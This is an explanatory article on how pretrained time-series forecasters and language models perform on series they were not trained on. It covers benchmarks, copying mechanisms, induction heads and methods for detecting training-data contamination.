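# What zero-shot time-series forecasting tells us about general-purpose AI models on unfamiliar tasks

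## The question and the terms it needs

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a shop's daily sales or a country's monthly inflation. Forecasting it means predicting the next values from the ones already known. For most of the subject's history, a forecaster chose a statistical model, fitted it to the series, and refitted it as new data came in. Since about 2023, developers have also trained neural networks on very large, mixed collections of series, and other people can apply these networks to their own series without further training.

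Zero-shot forecasts are often as good as those from methods fitted to the series, and sometimes better. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, compiled results from GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, as they stood in July 2026. Lower scores are better, and repeating the last season's values scores 1. An automatic version of ARIMA, a classical statistical method, scored 0.912. N-BEATS, the best of the listed neural networks trained on the benchmark's own data, scored 0.816. Three networks with no training on the tasks scored between 0.485 and 0.516.

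Other comparisons are closer. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) tested Google's TimesFM-3 on 101 macroeconomic series, using values from after its documented training data ends, and found it statistically indistinguishable from the classical methods. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes these models as competitive with finely tuned models trained for the task, but no better. The statistician Rob Hyndman is more sceptical. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (2026), he sees a real change in how organisations produce forecasts but no demonstrated general gain in accuracy.

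Even when a zero-shot model only ties with a fitted one, the result needs explaining, because only the fitted model had its parameters estimated from the data. More surprisingly, some researchers reuse language models, which were trained on text, to forecast time series. *Reverso* (2026) lists several such attempts, though *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes doubts about whether they add anything to simpler methods.

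This matters beyond forecasting because people now give general-purpose models, mostly large language models, many kinds of work they weren't specifically trained to do. There is usually little evidence for judging in advance how well they will do it. Forecasting is a small case in which performance is easy to measure. The actual values become known with time, the error is a number, there are competing methods that take little compute to run, and a researcher who needs an unseen series can generate one. The question is whether zero-shot forecasting is an instance of the same thing, a model doing well at what it was not trained for, and if so, whether the conditions under which it works tell us when to expect success elsewhere.

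The analogy needs care because what carries over from one case to another depends on what is unfamiliar. For a network trained to forecast on a trillion time-series data points, only the series is new. A language model is further from its training when it extends a column of numbers or attempts a legal or biological task with few counterparts in its data.

### Fitting a model and reusing one

A forecast's horizon is the number of steps ahead it covers, so a forecast of monthly sales for the next year has a horizon of 12. The context is the stretch of history the model receives as input. Forecasting here means extending a sequence of numbers, which is a different skill from estimating the probability that a bill passes or a war ends by a given date.

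A pretrained forecaster is a network trained once on many time series and then used on new ones without changing its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Much of the literature calls this a "time-series foundation model". A current example is TimesFM-3, which Jain and Sen introduced at the end of August (*TimesFM-3*, 2026). It has 330 million weights and was trained on more than a trillion time points from real and synthetic series. It takes in a history in blocks of 32 values and returns nine quantiles for every future step: a value that the outcome should fall below 10% of the time, another for 20%, and so on up to 90%.

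Zero-shot use means using a model on a task without any training on that task, so its weights do not change. The model may still have seen the data during its earlier training, which Chen and Wang treat as a separate matter. Contamination, the presence of test data in the training data, can inflate a zero-shot score.

Task-specific training means fitting a model to data from the task it will perform. The term covers both fitting an ARIMA model to 48 monthly values and training a neural network on thousands of series from one retailer.

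Both methods in this contrast have access to the history of the series. In the main experiment by Ebrahim and colleagues, every method received the same context of between 24 and 200 values. ARIMA used that context as training data to estimate its parameters, whereas TimesFM-3 took it as input to a function that was already fixed. The classical methods had a small advantage, because the researchers also gave them the length of the seasonal cycle, while TimesFM-3 received only the raw numbers.

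The pretrained network draws on what it learned from other series, which should help most when the series being forecast is short. The results are consistent with this. Twenty-four monthly values cover only two yearly cycles, too few for the automatic classical methods to estimate a seasonal pattern, so these methods fell back on non-seasonal models and made their largest errors. When series generated by a seasonal ARIMA process had four or more cycles, automatic ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. Ebrahim and colleagues note that their design can establish what the network does but not why.

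### The classical baselines and the error measure

Four classical methods recur as standards of comparison.

- Seasonal naive repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, so the forecast for next July is last July's figure.
- Exponential smoothing takes a weighted average of past values in which older values count for less; fuller versions, with the abbreviation ETS, treat the trend and the seasonal pattern in the same way.
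- ARIMA predicts the next value, or the next change, from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors.
- Theta averages a straight-line trend with a smoothed forecast, after adjusting for the season.

Software now chooses the settings of ETS and ARIMA automatically. An average of several classical forecasts is usually a stronger baseline than any one of them, so Ebrahim and colleagues included one. The result of a comparison depends a good deal on how well researchers set up these baselines. Hyndman's main complaint about the literature on pretrained forecasters is that researchers often implement the statistical methods poorly or leave them out.

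To compare methods across series with different units, forecasters commonly use the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. For a history of $T$ values $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, a horizon of $H$ steps and forecasts $\hat{y}_{T+h}$, it is

$$
\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|y_{T+h}-\hat{y}_{T+h}\right|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left|y_t-y_{t-m}\right|}
$$

where $m$ is the length of the seasonal cycle: 12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern, 1 for data with no season. The top line is the forecast's average miss. The bottom line is the average miss that the naive rule would have made over the known history. Suppose the naive rule missed a shop's past sales by 4 units on average, and a new forecast misses the following weeks by 3. The MASE is 3/4, or 0.75. Lower is better, the units cancel, and the measure still works when some actual values are zero, where percentage errors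 break down.

A forecast can have a MASE above 1 and still match or beat the naive forecast over the same period. The denominator is calculated from past data and, for non-seasonal series, measures errors only one step ahead, while the numerator may cover many steps. In a random walk, where every change is pure chance, the best possible forecast is the last known value, and its typical error grows with the square root of the horizon. If the changes are normally distributed, its average error over 12 steps is about 2.4 times the one-step error, so its MASE is about 2.4. A short history also makes the score noisier, since with 24 monthly values the denominator averages only 12 year-over-year differences. Comparing two methods on the same series is safer than relying on either one's absolute score.

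The GIFT-Eval figures above come from a score that measures the accuracy of a whole set of quantiles, not from MASE. The score therefore depends on how well a model forecasts the spread of possible outcomes as well as the middle. A large lead on it need not mean an equally large lead in single-number forecasts.

### What "new" can mean

A task can be new to a model in at least three ways, and success on a task that is new in one way is only weak evidence of how the model will do on tasks that are new in another.

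The mildest kind of novelty is new values of a known series. The training data for TimesFM-3 include Wikipedia page views up to November 2023. If it forecasts the traffic of one of those pages in 2026, the outcome is new, but the model's training covered the page's earlier ups and downs. Chen and Wang do not count this as leakage, as long as the outcomes were unavailable in training. The test on 101 macroeconomic series guarantees only this kind of novelty.

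A task can also involve a new series from a known domain, such as sales at a shop that opened last spring when the training data include thousands of other shops. Ebrahim and colleagues generated 7,200 artificial series from nine mathematical processes, so TimesFM-3 could not have been trained on those exact numbers. But the model's training data are partly synthetic and may well contain series from similar processes. The researchers say they can neither measure this familiarity nor assume which side it favours.

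The most unfamiliar tasks involve a new domain, or a new relationship within an old one. A network trained on retail and traffic data might have to forecast the brightness of a star. *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that astronomical data have unusual noise and spacing in time, and treats the usefulness of pretrained forecasters there as an open question. A familiar quantity can also start to follow an unfamiliar rule, as electricity prices do when a government caps them.

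The term "unseen" is equally broad for language models. It covers this year's edition of an exam, a different exam in a well-covered subject, and a task with no close counterpart in the training text. A good result on the first is a poor predictor of performance on the last.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In forecasting, let $x$ be the history and $y$ what follows it. In one form of shift, the model receives values of $x$ that were rare or absent in training, but the relation between $x$ and $y$ stays the same. In the other, the relation itself changes, so the same $x$ leads to a different $y$.

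A bakery that grows tenfold but keeps its weekly pattern is an easy case of changed inputs. Many networks subtract the average of each history and divide by its spread, which makes the large bakery look much like the small one. They then forecast the rescaled series and undo the scaling. Chen and Wang note that this helps with shifts in level and scale but does not replace explicit treatment of sudden breaks or drifting parameters.

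The input may not show that a relation has changed. A savings balance and the water level behind a dam could have identical histories, each rising by the same amount every day for fifty days. The balance will probably keep rising, but the water will stop at the spillway. A model can't distinguish the two from the numbers alone, so one trained mostly on one kind of series will be wrong about the other. If the change already shows in the context, a good forecaster can adapt to it, which is why Ebrahim and colleagues placed their artificial breaks 70% of the way through the history. No method can forecast a break that comes without warning after the history ends, so we would learn nothing about the model from a failure to predict one.

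### Capability surprise

A capability surprise is performance on a task well above or well below what informed people expected from a model's training and earlier scores. An upward surprise is an ability few people predicted, and a downward surprise is a failure at something the model's other results suggested it could do. Because expectations differ, the same result can surprise one observer and not another.

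Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic raised this concern early, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They observed that a language model's overall prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters, but its ability at any particular task may not improve in the same way. They compared this with the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a given day. Their best-known example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI built in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

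Some of that jump may come from the scoring, which counts a sum as correct only if every digit is correct. If a model got each of three digits right independently, success rates per digit of about 22%, 43% and 93% would make 1%, 8% and 80% of its answers fully correct. The improvement per digit would still be large, but it would look much less sudden. MASE has no such threshold, which is one reason forecasting is convenient for studying transfer.

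In another experiment, closer to the forecasting puzzle, Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. They chose the task because they think nobody should use a language model for it, and because developers had not built the models to do it. Larger models were more accurate. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63%, against 66% for COMPAS, a risk score designed for the purpose. The model also reproduced COMPAS's racial bias, wrongly predicting reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

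Coming within three points of a purpose-built tool may not be very impressive when the tool is right only two times in three and earlier research had found that people with little or no experience of criminal justice do about as well. A near tie can mean that the general model is good, or that the task leaves little for specialised training to gain. The same is true in forecasting. All sensible methods tie on a random walk, because its past changes don't help predict future ones.

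Four years later, official assessments still describe the problem. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that "new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably" and that results on tests before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in practice. Several AI systems reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, significantly earlier than many experts had predicted, according to the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). But in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems that could answer expert-level science questions still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

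## How a pretrained model forecasts a series it has never seen

Zero-shot forecasting with neural networks predates the current models by a few years. In *Meta-learning framework with applications to zero-shot time-series forecasting*, Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2020) trained N-BEATS on the 100,000 series of the M4 forecasting competition, then applied it to other collections of series without changing its weights. They did this because a company that wanted a neural forecaster first had to gather a large data set of its own, whereas a classical method needed only the series at hand.

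On the 3,003 series of M3, an earlier competition, the transferred network had an error of 12.44%, against 13.01% for Theta, the competition's winner. On a set of tourism statistics, its error was 18.82%, against 20.88% for Theta. Versions of N-BEATS trained on the target collections had errors of 12.37% and 18.52%, so skipping that training raised the error only slightly. However, M3 covers much the same domains as M4, so most of its series were new to the network but came from familiar kinds of sources.

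Models trained on M4 did not always forecast other collections well. On the hourly electricity use of 370 customers, the M4-trained N-BEATS did slightly worse than Theta. Oreshkin and colleagues also trained another neural forecaster, DeepAR, on M4. It did much worse than Theta on both M3 and tourism, with errors of 14.76% and 24.79%, although it was competitive when trained directly on those collections. N-BEATS and DeepAR had the same training data, so the difference between their results must come from how they used it.

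### Slow learning in training, fast adaptation in use

Oreshkin and colleagues explain their result as meta-learning, or learning to learn, which involves two loops. The slow loop is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights over many thousands of series. The fast loop runs inside the network each time it processes a series, changing intermediate quantities to suit that series while the weights stay fixed. ARIMA has only the fast loop, since it estimates its parameters from one history by a rule that statisticians wrote, whereas N-BEATS adapts to each series by a rule shaped in training.

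N-BEATS is a chain of blocks. Block $\ell$ takes an input $x_\ell$ and produces a reconstruction of part of it, $\hat{x}_\ell$, and a partial forecast, $\hat{y}_\ell$. The next block receives whatever the reconstruction left unexplained, and the final forecast is the sum of the partial ones:

$$
x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell - \hat{x}_\ell, \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_{\ell} \hat{y}_\ell
$$

Suppose the first block picks up a rising trend in a series of hotel stays. It adds the trend's continuation to the forecast and subtracts the trend from the history, which makes the seasonal pattern easier for the next block to extract. Real blocks don't necessarily separate trend and seasonality this cleanly, but what each one does depends on what the earlier ones extracted from the series. Oreshkin and colleagues use a linear approximation to show that the subtraction can have the same effect as changing the weights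 of a block's last layer.

They tested the idea by giving every block the same weights, so that a longer chain added adaptation steps but no parameters. Going from one block to many lowered the error from 12.60% to 12.44% on M3 and from 20.40% to 18.82% on tourism, with no further gains beyond about 30 blocks. This is reasonable evidence for the fast loop, but a single block already beat Theta on both collections. That single block accounts for nearly three quarters of the advantage over Theta on M3 and less than a quarter on tourism. Much of the success on M3 may therefore come from a fixed mapping that suits this kind of data, with little adaptation to the individual series.

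### One series through TimesFM-3

Most current forecasting models use the transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Suppose we give TimesFM-3 the last 96 months of a town's electricity use and want a forecast of the next 12. The steps below follow the accounts by Jain and Sen and by Ebrahim and colleagues.

The model first rescales the series, as in the bakery example, and removes any strong straight-line trend. It then cuts the 96 values into three patches of 32 and converts each patch into a token, which here is a list of 1,280 numbers. Masked placeholder tokens stand for the months to be forecast.

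The tokens pass through 20 layers, whose main operation is attention. To update a token, attention computes a query for that token, and a key and a value for each token it may draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more its value contributes to the updated token. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are the same for every series, but the matches depend on the input. According to Chen and Wang, this is how a network with fixed parameters can weight the past differently for each history. Each layer runs 16 of these operations, called heads, in parallel.

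In some layers, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens in the same series. In the layers between them, tokens attend to other series at the same date, so the model could use the town's temperatures if we supplied them. With a single series, those layers have no other data to combine with it.

The model produces output in patches of 64 steps, more than enough for 12 months. It restores the original scale and trend, and uses the median of its nine quantiles as the single-number forecast. TimesFM-3 predicts the whole horizon at once, whereas earlier versions generated one patch at a time and fed each one back in as input, so errors could accumulate.

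The model receives only the raw numbers, so it has to learn during training how to infer the yearly cycle from patches that don't line up with the calendar. If the series starts in January, the Januaries fall at positions 1, 13 and 25 of the first patch and at 5, 17 and 29 of the second. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* that patches can distort a repeating pattern when they don't line up with it.

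### Chronos and the effect of turning values into tokens

Chronos, which Amazon researchers released in 2024, is closer to a language model. It rescales a series, rounds each value to one of a fixed set of levels, and treats each level as a word. A standard language-model architecture then learns to predict the next word. The model outputs a probability for every level. The software draws a value from those probabilities, adds it to the series and repeats the process.

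This discards useful information. The levels for 0.50 and 0.51 start training as unrelated random vectors, and the network has to learn that they are neighbours. Amazon's later model, Chronos-Bolt, went back to continuous inputs in patches and predicted quantiles, and its developers had checked these changes on the standard benchmarks. Yet the original Chronos was more accurate on chaotic systems, a result Yu and colleagues call surprising. This is a small example of a capability surprise, because the models' ranking on familiar benchmarks did not hold on a new kind of data.

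Yu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the inputs. Rounding makes neighbouring values more distinct in the network's input, and attention in Chronos concentrates on the few best-matching places in the history, while in Chronos-Bolt it spreads over more of the context.

The training objective also affects the forecast. One experiment used a history that jumped at random between 0 and 1. An earlier version of TimesFM, trained to minimise squared error, moved towards the mean, 0.5. That forecast has the lowest expected squared error, although 0.5 never occurs in the series. Chronos-Bolt moved towards a median, which in this case can be any number between 0 and 1. Chronos forecast either 0 or 1.

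### Averaging over patterns from training

The architecture alone doesn't explain why the output is a sensible forecast. One explanation starts from what an ideal forecaster would do. Suppose each series comes from some process with parameters $\phi$, and the training data reflect how common each process is. Given a history $x$, the ideal forecast for the future $y$ is

$$
p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid x)\, d\phi, \qquad p(\phi \mid x) \propto p(x \mid \phi)\, p(\phi)
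$$

Here $p(\phi)$ is how common a process $\phi$ is, and $p(x \mid \phi)$ is how likely that process is to generate the history $x$. The weight of each process in the forecast is the product of the two, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. Statisticians call the weighted forecast the posterior predictive distribution.

Suppose a toy training set has equal numbers of two kinds of series. In persistent series, each move has an 80% chance of going in the same direction as the previous one. In erratic series, the chance is 50%. A new series has kept its direction in 8 moves out of 10. A persistent series is 6.9 times as likely as an erratic one to do this, so the probability that the new series is persistent is 87%, and the probability that its next move keeps the same direction is 76%. If it had kept its direction in 32 moves out of 40, the same proportion, these probabilities would be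 over 99.9% and about 80%.

In either kind of series, only the latest move affects the next one, but the older moves help show which kind of series this is. Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, prove a general version of this point. If the next value depends on the last $P$ values, and several processes could plausibly have produced those values, then a network shared across series needs more than $P$ values to reach the lowest possible error. They also simulated 1,000 series in which each value depended on the previous two. Networks fitted to one series each came close to the lowest error with two inputs, while a shared network, which had more possible processes to rule out, needed many more.

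This is a form of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input alone, without changing its weights. Some researchers give the same Bayesian explanation for in-context learning in language models. But the formula describes the best possible forecast, and training only pushes a network towards it. The network may match or approach that forecast by some other computation.

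Butera and colleagues looked for signs that two pretrained forecasters, Moirai 2 and Timer-XL, identify the process behind a series, using traffic, energy and climate data. They gave each model the latest 24 values, preceded by an older stretch of the same series that ended two weeks earlier. The older stretch was too old to contain much direct information about the next day, but on most of the data sets, lengthening it reduced the error in much the same way as lengthening an unbroken history. Butera and colleagues conclude that the models use part of the input to identify the process.

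Copying could also explain the result. A model that searched the input for a similar day and repeated what followed would benefit from having more old days to search. The gap was 336 hours, exactly 14 days, so the daily and weekly cycles stayed aligned when the researchers joined the two stretches.

### Copying from the context

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, made such copying into an explicit algorithm. They had noticed that Chronos often forecast chaotic systems by finding a stretch of the history similar to the latest one and repeating what came next. Their algorithm has one setting, the match length $D$:

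1. Take the last $D$ values of the history.
2. Compute the Euclidean distance between them and every earlier run of $D$ values, leaving out the runs that end in the last $D$ positions.
3. Choose the run with the smallest distance.
4. Copy everything that followed it, up to the end of the history. If the forecast has to be longer, repeat the copied stretch.

If the history is 3, 7, 4, 1, 2, 6, 5, 1, 3, 7 and $D = 2$, the last two values are 3 and 7, and there are seven earlier pairs to compare them with.

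| Earlier pair | Distance from (3, 7) | Value that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 | 0 | 4 |
| 7, 4 | 5.0 | 1 |
| 4, 1 | 6.1 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 2, 6 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 6, 5 | 3.6 | 1 |
| 5, 1 | 6.3 | 3 |

The opening pair matches exactly, so the forecast is 4, 1, 2, 6, 5, 1, 3, 7, then the same eight values again. If the second value of the history had been 9 instead of 7, the pair 2, 6 would have been closest and the forecast would have begun 5, 1, 3. The algorithm uses no training data and estimates no parameters. It also can't produce a value that isn't in the history. Given the numbers 1 to 10 in order, it forecasts 9, 10, 9, 10.

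Zhang and Gilpin compared copying with six pretrained forecasters on 135 chaotic systems from fields such as neuroscience, climate science and astrophysics. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, and the Lyapunov time is how long they take to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Each model received 512 values of one variable and forecast the next 300, which covered ten Lyapunov times. They repeated this from 20 random starting points per system. Copying had the lowest error and best reproduced the long-run shape of the motion. It also took about a millionth of the computation of Chronos, the most accurate of the transformers.

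In a version of the test with slight noise, copying stayed accurate for 2.2 Lyapunov times on average, compared with 1.7 for Chronos, 1.1 for TimesFM-2.0 and 0.8 for Chronos-Bolt. Forecasts from TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and another model, Time-MoE, understated the oscillations and often quickly settled near the mean.

Once chaos has made the history useless for prediction, forecasting the mean gives the lowest expected squared error. These models settled near the mean before that point. One Lyapunov time ahead, copying from the history had an average error of 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 for TimesFM and 0.49 for Chronos-Bolt, so the history still contained useful information that they didn't use.

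Chronos outperformed its competitors at forecasting systems whose equations were new to it, but a copying rule that uses no physics did better still. Zhang and Gilpin say that a model that can't beat copying has arguably not learned the underlying physics.

Copying leaves much of even Chronos's forecasting unexplained. Chronos was more accurate than copying when histories were short, which Zhang and Gilpin attribute partly to its ability to continue a local trend. On other scientific data, copying ranked first for heartbeat recordings and electronic circuits, but Moirai 2 and Time-MoE had smaller average errors on a turbulent flow at 50 steps. Copying also assumes that the system keeps behaving as it did before, which is true of these chaotic systems but not of many business and economic series.

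The copying account predicts that a longer history offers closer matches, with the typical distance to the best match shrinking in proportion to $L^{-1/d}$, where $L$ is the length of the history and $d$ is the dimension of the shape that the system traces out over time. Halving the distance takes four times as much history when $d = 2$ and sixteen times as much when $d = 4$. The copying algorithm's error on the next step followed this pattern closely. Copying would also explain why other researchers had measured a power law of this kind when they used language models to continue series from dynamical systems, a result that had no settled explanation.

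### The link to induction heads

Language models contain a simple version of context parroting, with a match length of one token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes pairs of attention heads that together complete repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat". The first head adds to each token some information about the token before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head finds the token marked this way and makes "sat" a more likely continuation.

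The evidence that this mechanism matters is strongest in small models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removing induction heads from small models made only of attention layers damages their in-context learning. The heads also appear abruptly during training, just as in-context learning improves. The mechanism is more complex in larger models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) notes that the early evidence came from models with one to three layers. It also compares induction heads with a rival explanation, function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task the examples illustrate.

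Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several induction heads together could match longer runs, and that this may explain why models trained on text can extend columns of numbers. They offer this as a parallel and did not look for the heads. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It disabled 476 components of a language model one at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting periodic series. Disabling one head in layer 20 raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 3.40 on periodic series but only 0.13 on control inputs. Disabling two components in layer 1 together did 51% more damage than the sum of their separate effects, a sign that they form a circuit. The paper suggests that this circuit tracks repetition in both numbers and text.

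If so, it is less surprising that a language model can forecast a periodic series. The numbers are very different from its training data, but the model has had to continue repeated sequences throughout training.

### What researchers find inside pretrained forecasters

*Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* (Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of copying in a pretrained forecaster. Some attention heads in Chronos are sharp, meaning that for each future step they put nearly all their attention on one place in the history, which moves forward as the forecast does. Other heads are diffuse and spread their attention widely. The researchers could remove diffuse heads without disturbing the copying, but removing a single sharp head could break it.

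They also present attention as a weighted average. If all the keys have the same length, the weight on position $i$ of the history is

$$
w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert q - k_i \rVert^2 / 2\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\lVert q - k_j \rVert^2 / 2\tau\right)}
$$

where $q$ is the query, $k_i$ is the key at that position, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Real keys differ in length, so Bao and colleagues also derive a more general form, but the simple one is enough to connect copying with the drift to the mean.

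We can apply the formula to the pairs in the table above, treating 3, 7 as the query and each earlier pair as a key. With $\tau = 0.25$, almost all the weight goes to the exact match, so the formula nearly copies the value that followed it and forecasts 4.02. With $\tau = 50$, the weights are nearly equal and the forecast is 3.2, close to the plain average of the values that followed the keys. This average is over places in the history, whereas the Bayesian formula averages over processes learned in training, so an attention head that spreads its weight widely is not evidence that a network averages over processes.

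Other findings are hard to explain by copying alone. Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, found internal representations of concepts such as trend and periodicity, and steered a model's forecasts by altering them. The copying algorithm has no representation of trend. The experiments show that changing these representations changes the forecasts, but do not establish that ordinary forecasts depend on them.

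Very short histories raise another difficulty. Ebrahim and colleagues point out that TimesFM-3 receives 24 monthly values as a single, partly filled patch. Attention along time therefore has no earlier patch of data to retrieve from. The network could still learn to repeat the value from 12 places earlier within the patch, but it would do so with weights trained for that purpose rather than by searching the history as Chronos does.

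The evidence so far suggests that pretrained models forecast through a mixture of copying and other mechanisms, in proportions that depend on the model and the data. The clearest demonstrations of copying come from Chronos on chaotic systems, where copying works unusually well. Bao and colleagues found that they could remove 28% of the attention heads from several forecasters while losing at most 6% of performance on GIFT-Eval. This is consistent with either a simple mechanism or several mechanisms that can substitute for one another.

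### When the pattern is in neither place

A forecaster that copies works only if the pattern appears in the context. Its training data can be quite different, as long as it learned to match and repeat. It should therefore do well on the vibrations of an unfamiliar machine once the history covers several cycles. If a forecaster instead averages over learned processes, the pattern must be in its training data, and the context only has to be long enough for it to recognise the pattern. Such a forecaster could predict that a growing series will level off before the history shows any sign of it, because similar series in its training data levelled off.

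When a pattern appears in neither the training data nor the series so far, both accounts predict that the forecast will fail, but in different ways. In the dam example, the water is rising steadily and will soon reach the spillway. If the training data contained no reservoirs, the Bayesian formula would still divide all the weight among processes the model has learned, leaving none for the possibility that the series comes from some other process. The weight would go to processes that fit a steady rise, so the model would forecast a continued rise. If those processes agreed with one another, the quantiles would also be close together. More days of the same rise would make the forecast more confident without making it more accurate.

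Pure copying with a match length of two would repeat the last two levels indefinitely. If the spillway is only slightly higher than those levels, this could be the better forecast, but only by chance. A forecaster that removed the trend, copied what was left and then restored the trend would continue the rise, as the averaging forecaster would. A single success or failure on such a task is therefore weak evidence about which mechanism a model uses.

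One practical advantage of copying is that a large distance to the best match shows that nothing in the history is similar. For averaging, the corresponding sign would be a low probability for the whole history under every learned process, but TimesFM-3's nine quantiles describe only the future, so they don't include that probability.

Few patterns are wholly new. The training data may include falling trends and cycles of many lengths, but never a falling trend with a 17-day cycle. A network that represents trend and period separately, as the work of Wiliński and colleagues suggests some do, might handle that combination, while a network that had only stored whole examples would not. Whether a task counts as new therefore depends on which parts a model can recombine as well as on what its training data contained.

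## Checking that the task is new to the model

A zero-shot score is hard to interpret unless we know what the model was trained on. Suppose a pretrained forecaster predicts last March's traffic on a motorway almost perfectly. It may be good at forecasting traffic, or its training data may have included that motorway in March or a parallel road with the same jams. We should expect an equally good forecast for next month only in the first case.

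Training and test data are likely to overlap because developers build their training collections from the same public archives that supply the benchmarks. Contamination means that the training data include the test values themselves or related series from the same period. The model may instead have seen only other data of the same kind. This domain familiarity makes a score misleading mainly for people whose own data are of a different kind.

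### The test values

In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 published models. Of the 401 data sets they found, only 6% had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. For instance, the developers of Lag-Llama and Timer pretrained their models on a set of Australian electricity demand data that the developers of Chronos and TimesFM used as a zero-shot test. Nobody can use those data to compare all four models fairly, though the overlap doesn't invalidate the Chronos result.

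The names of data sets are a poor guide to whether they overlap. The data set "Elecdemand" is part of the same Australian data, divided by 1,000. Chronos's training data include solar output from every US state at intervals of five minutes and one hour, while GIFT-Eval tests models on Alabama's solar output at intervals from ten minutes to a week. A search for matching values would miss both overlaps.

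Estimates of how much overlap improves a score vary widely. GIFT-Eval compares a version of the forecaster Moirai trained on data that excluded its test sets with an earlier version whose training data contained 0.1% of the test data. Meyer and colleagues calculated that the earlier version's average percentage error was 8 points lower at short horizons, 15 at medium and 29 at long ones. The rest of the training data also differed, so overlap may not explain the whole gap. The averages are also uncertain because the table behind them lists several of the same values for two different traffic data sets, apparently by mistake.

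In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) found a much smaller effect in Chronos, a released model. Its training files contain daily records from some US rain gauges but not from others in the same network. The researchers matched 299 stretches of rainfall, value by value, to the training files and compared them with 300 stretches from the other gauges, all from 2010 to 2014. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges in its training files. Five models from other families, whose published training data don't list any of the gauges in either group, also did worse on them, which suggests that this rainfall was harder to predict.

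After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues found that having seen a gauge was associated with a reduction in Chronos's loss of at most about 5–6%. For one version of the model, a reduction of that size would mean giving about 10% more probability to the values that occurred. The study could reliably have detected only a true gap of 11.5% or more. The upper limit is below 11.5% because the adjusted loss was higher on the gauges Chronos had seen.

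The researchers also planted series in extra training data to see how many exposures it takes to memorise one. Exact copies left a detectable trace in Chronos, TimesFM and Lag-Llama after 8 to 80 exposures. They estimate that any particular 576-day stretch had only about a 1 in 550 chance of appearing in full during Chronos's original training, though each day appeared about once as part of some other stretch. TimesFM also picked up near-copies and blends of the planted series, so checking only for exact copies would be less reassuring for that model.

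Moirai showed no trace even after 320 exposures. This seems to conflict with the large gains in the earlier comparison, but the planting experiment used only the small version of Moirai, which gained 4 points from leakage in that comparison, against 34 for the large version. The small effect for rain gauges is not a general rule, since Yang and colleagues also cite an experiment on language models in which a single copy of a test set in the training data measurably lowered the loss on that test set.

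### Detecting exposure from outside

Most users can't search a model's training data. In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead train the model briefly on the suspect data set. If that data set was already in the training data, the model's error should fall quickly while its weights barely change. An easy data set could have the same effect, so the researchers repeat the procedure with four reference models that weren't pretrained on time series. A small classifier turns the differences between the model and the reference models into a risk score. The researchers set the alarm threshold high enough that no clean data set in a validation sample exceeds it.

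The method outperformed the alternatives Li and colleagues tried, but it is not accurate enough to settle individual cases. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on contaminated data sets and its accuracy on clean ones, was 0.60 across 137 data sets and six models. Guessing would score 0.50. In a separate check on 50 newly collected data sets, it classified 97% of the model and data set pairs as clean. If it was equally accurate on clean data in the main test, it identified only about a quarter of the contaminated cases. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a data set is new to the model. The labels for which data sets were contaminated are also uncertain, because they come from the developers' documentation.

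For language models there is a more direct check, which is to ask for the values. A model that has read many economic reports may know a country's inflation rate in a given month, and it can use that knowledge when someone asks it to "forecast" the same month. *Recall Residualisation* proposes a way to remove this advantage. Let $s_t$ be the model's forecast or other signal for date $t$, and $r_t$ its answer when asked outright for the value. A regression splits the signal into a part that recall can account for and a remainder:

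$$
s_t = a + b\,r_t + e_t
$$

The correlation between the remainder $e_t$ and the true values measures the skill that is left. Across five leading language models and four public benchmarks, the correlation for apparent skill reached 0.93 before the adjustment. After it, no correlation exceeded 0.17 in absolute value.

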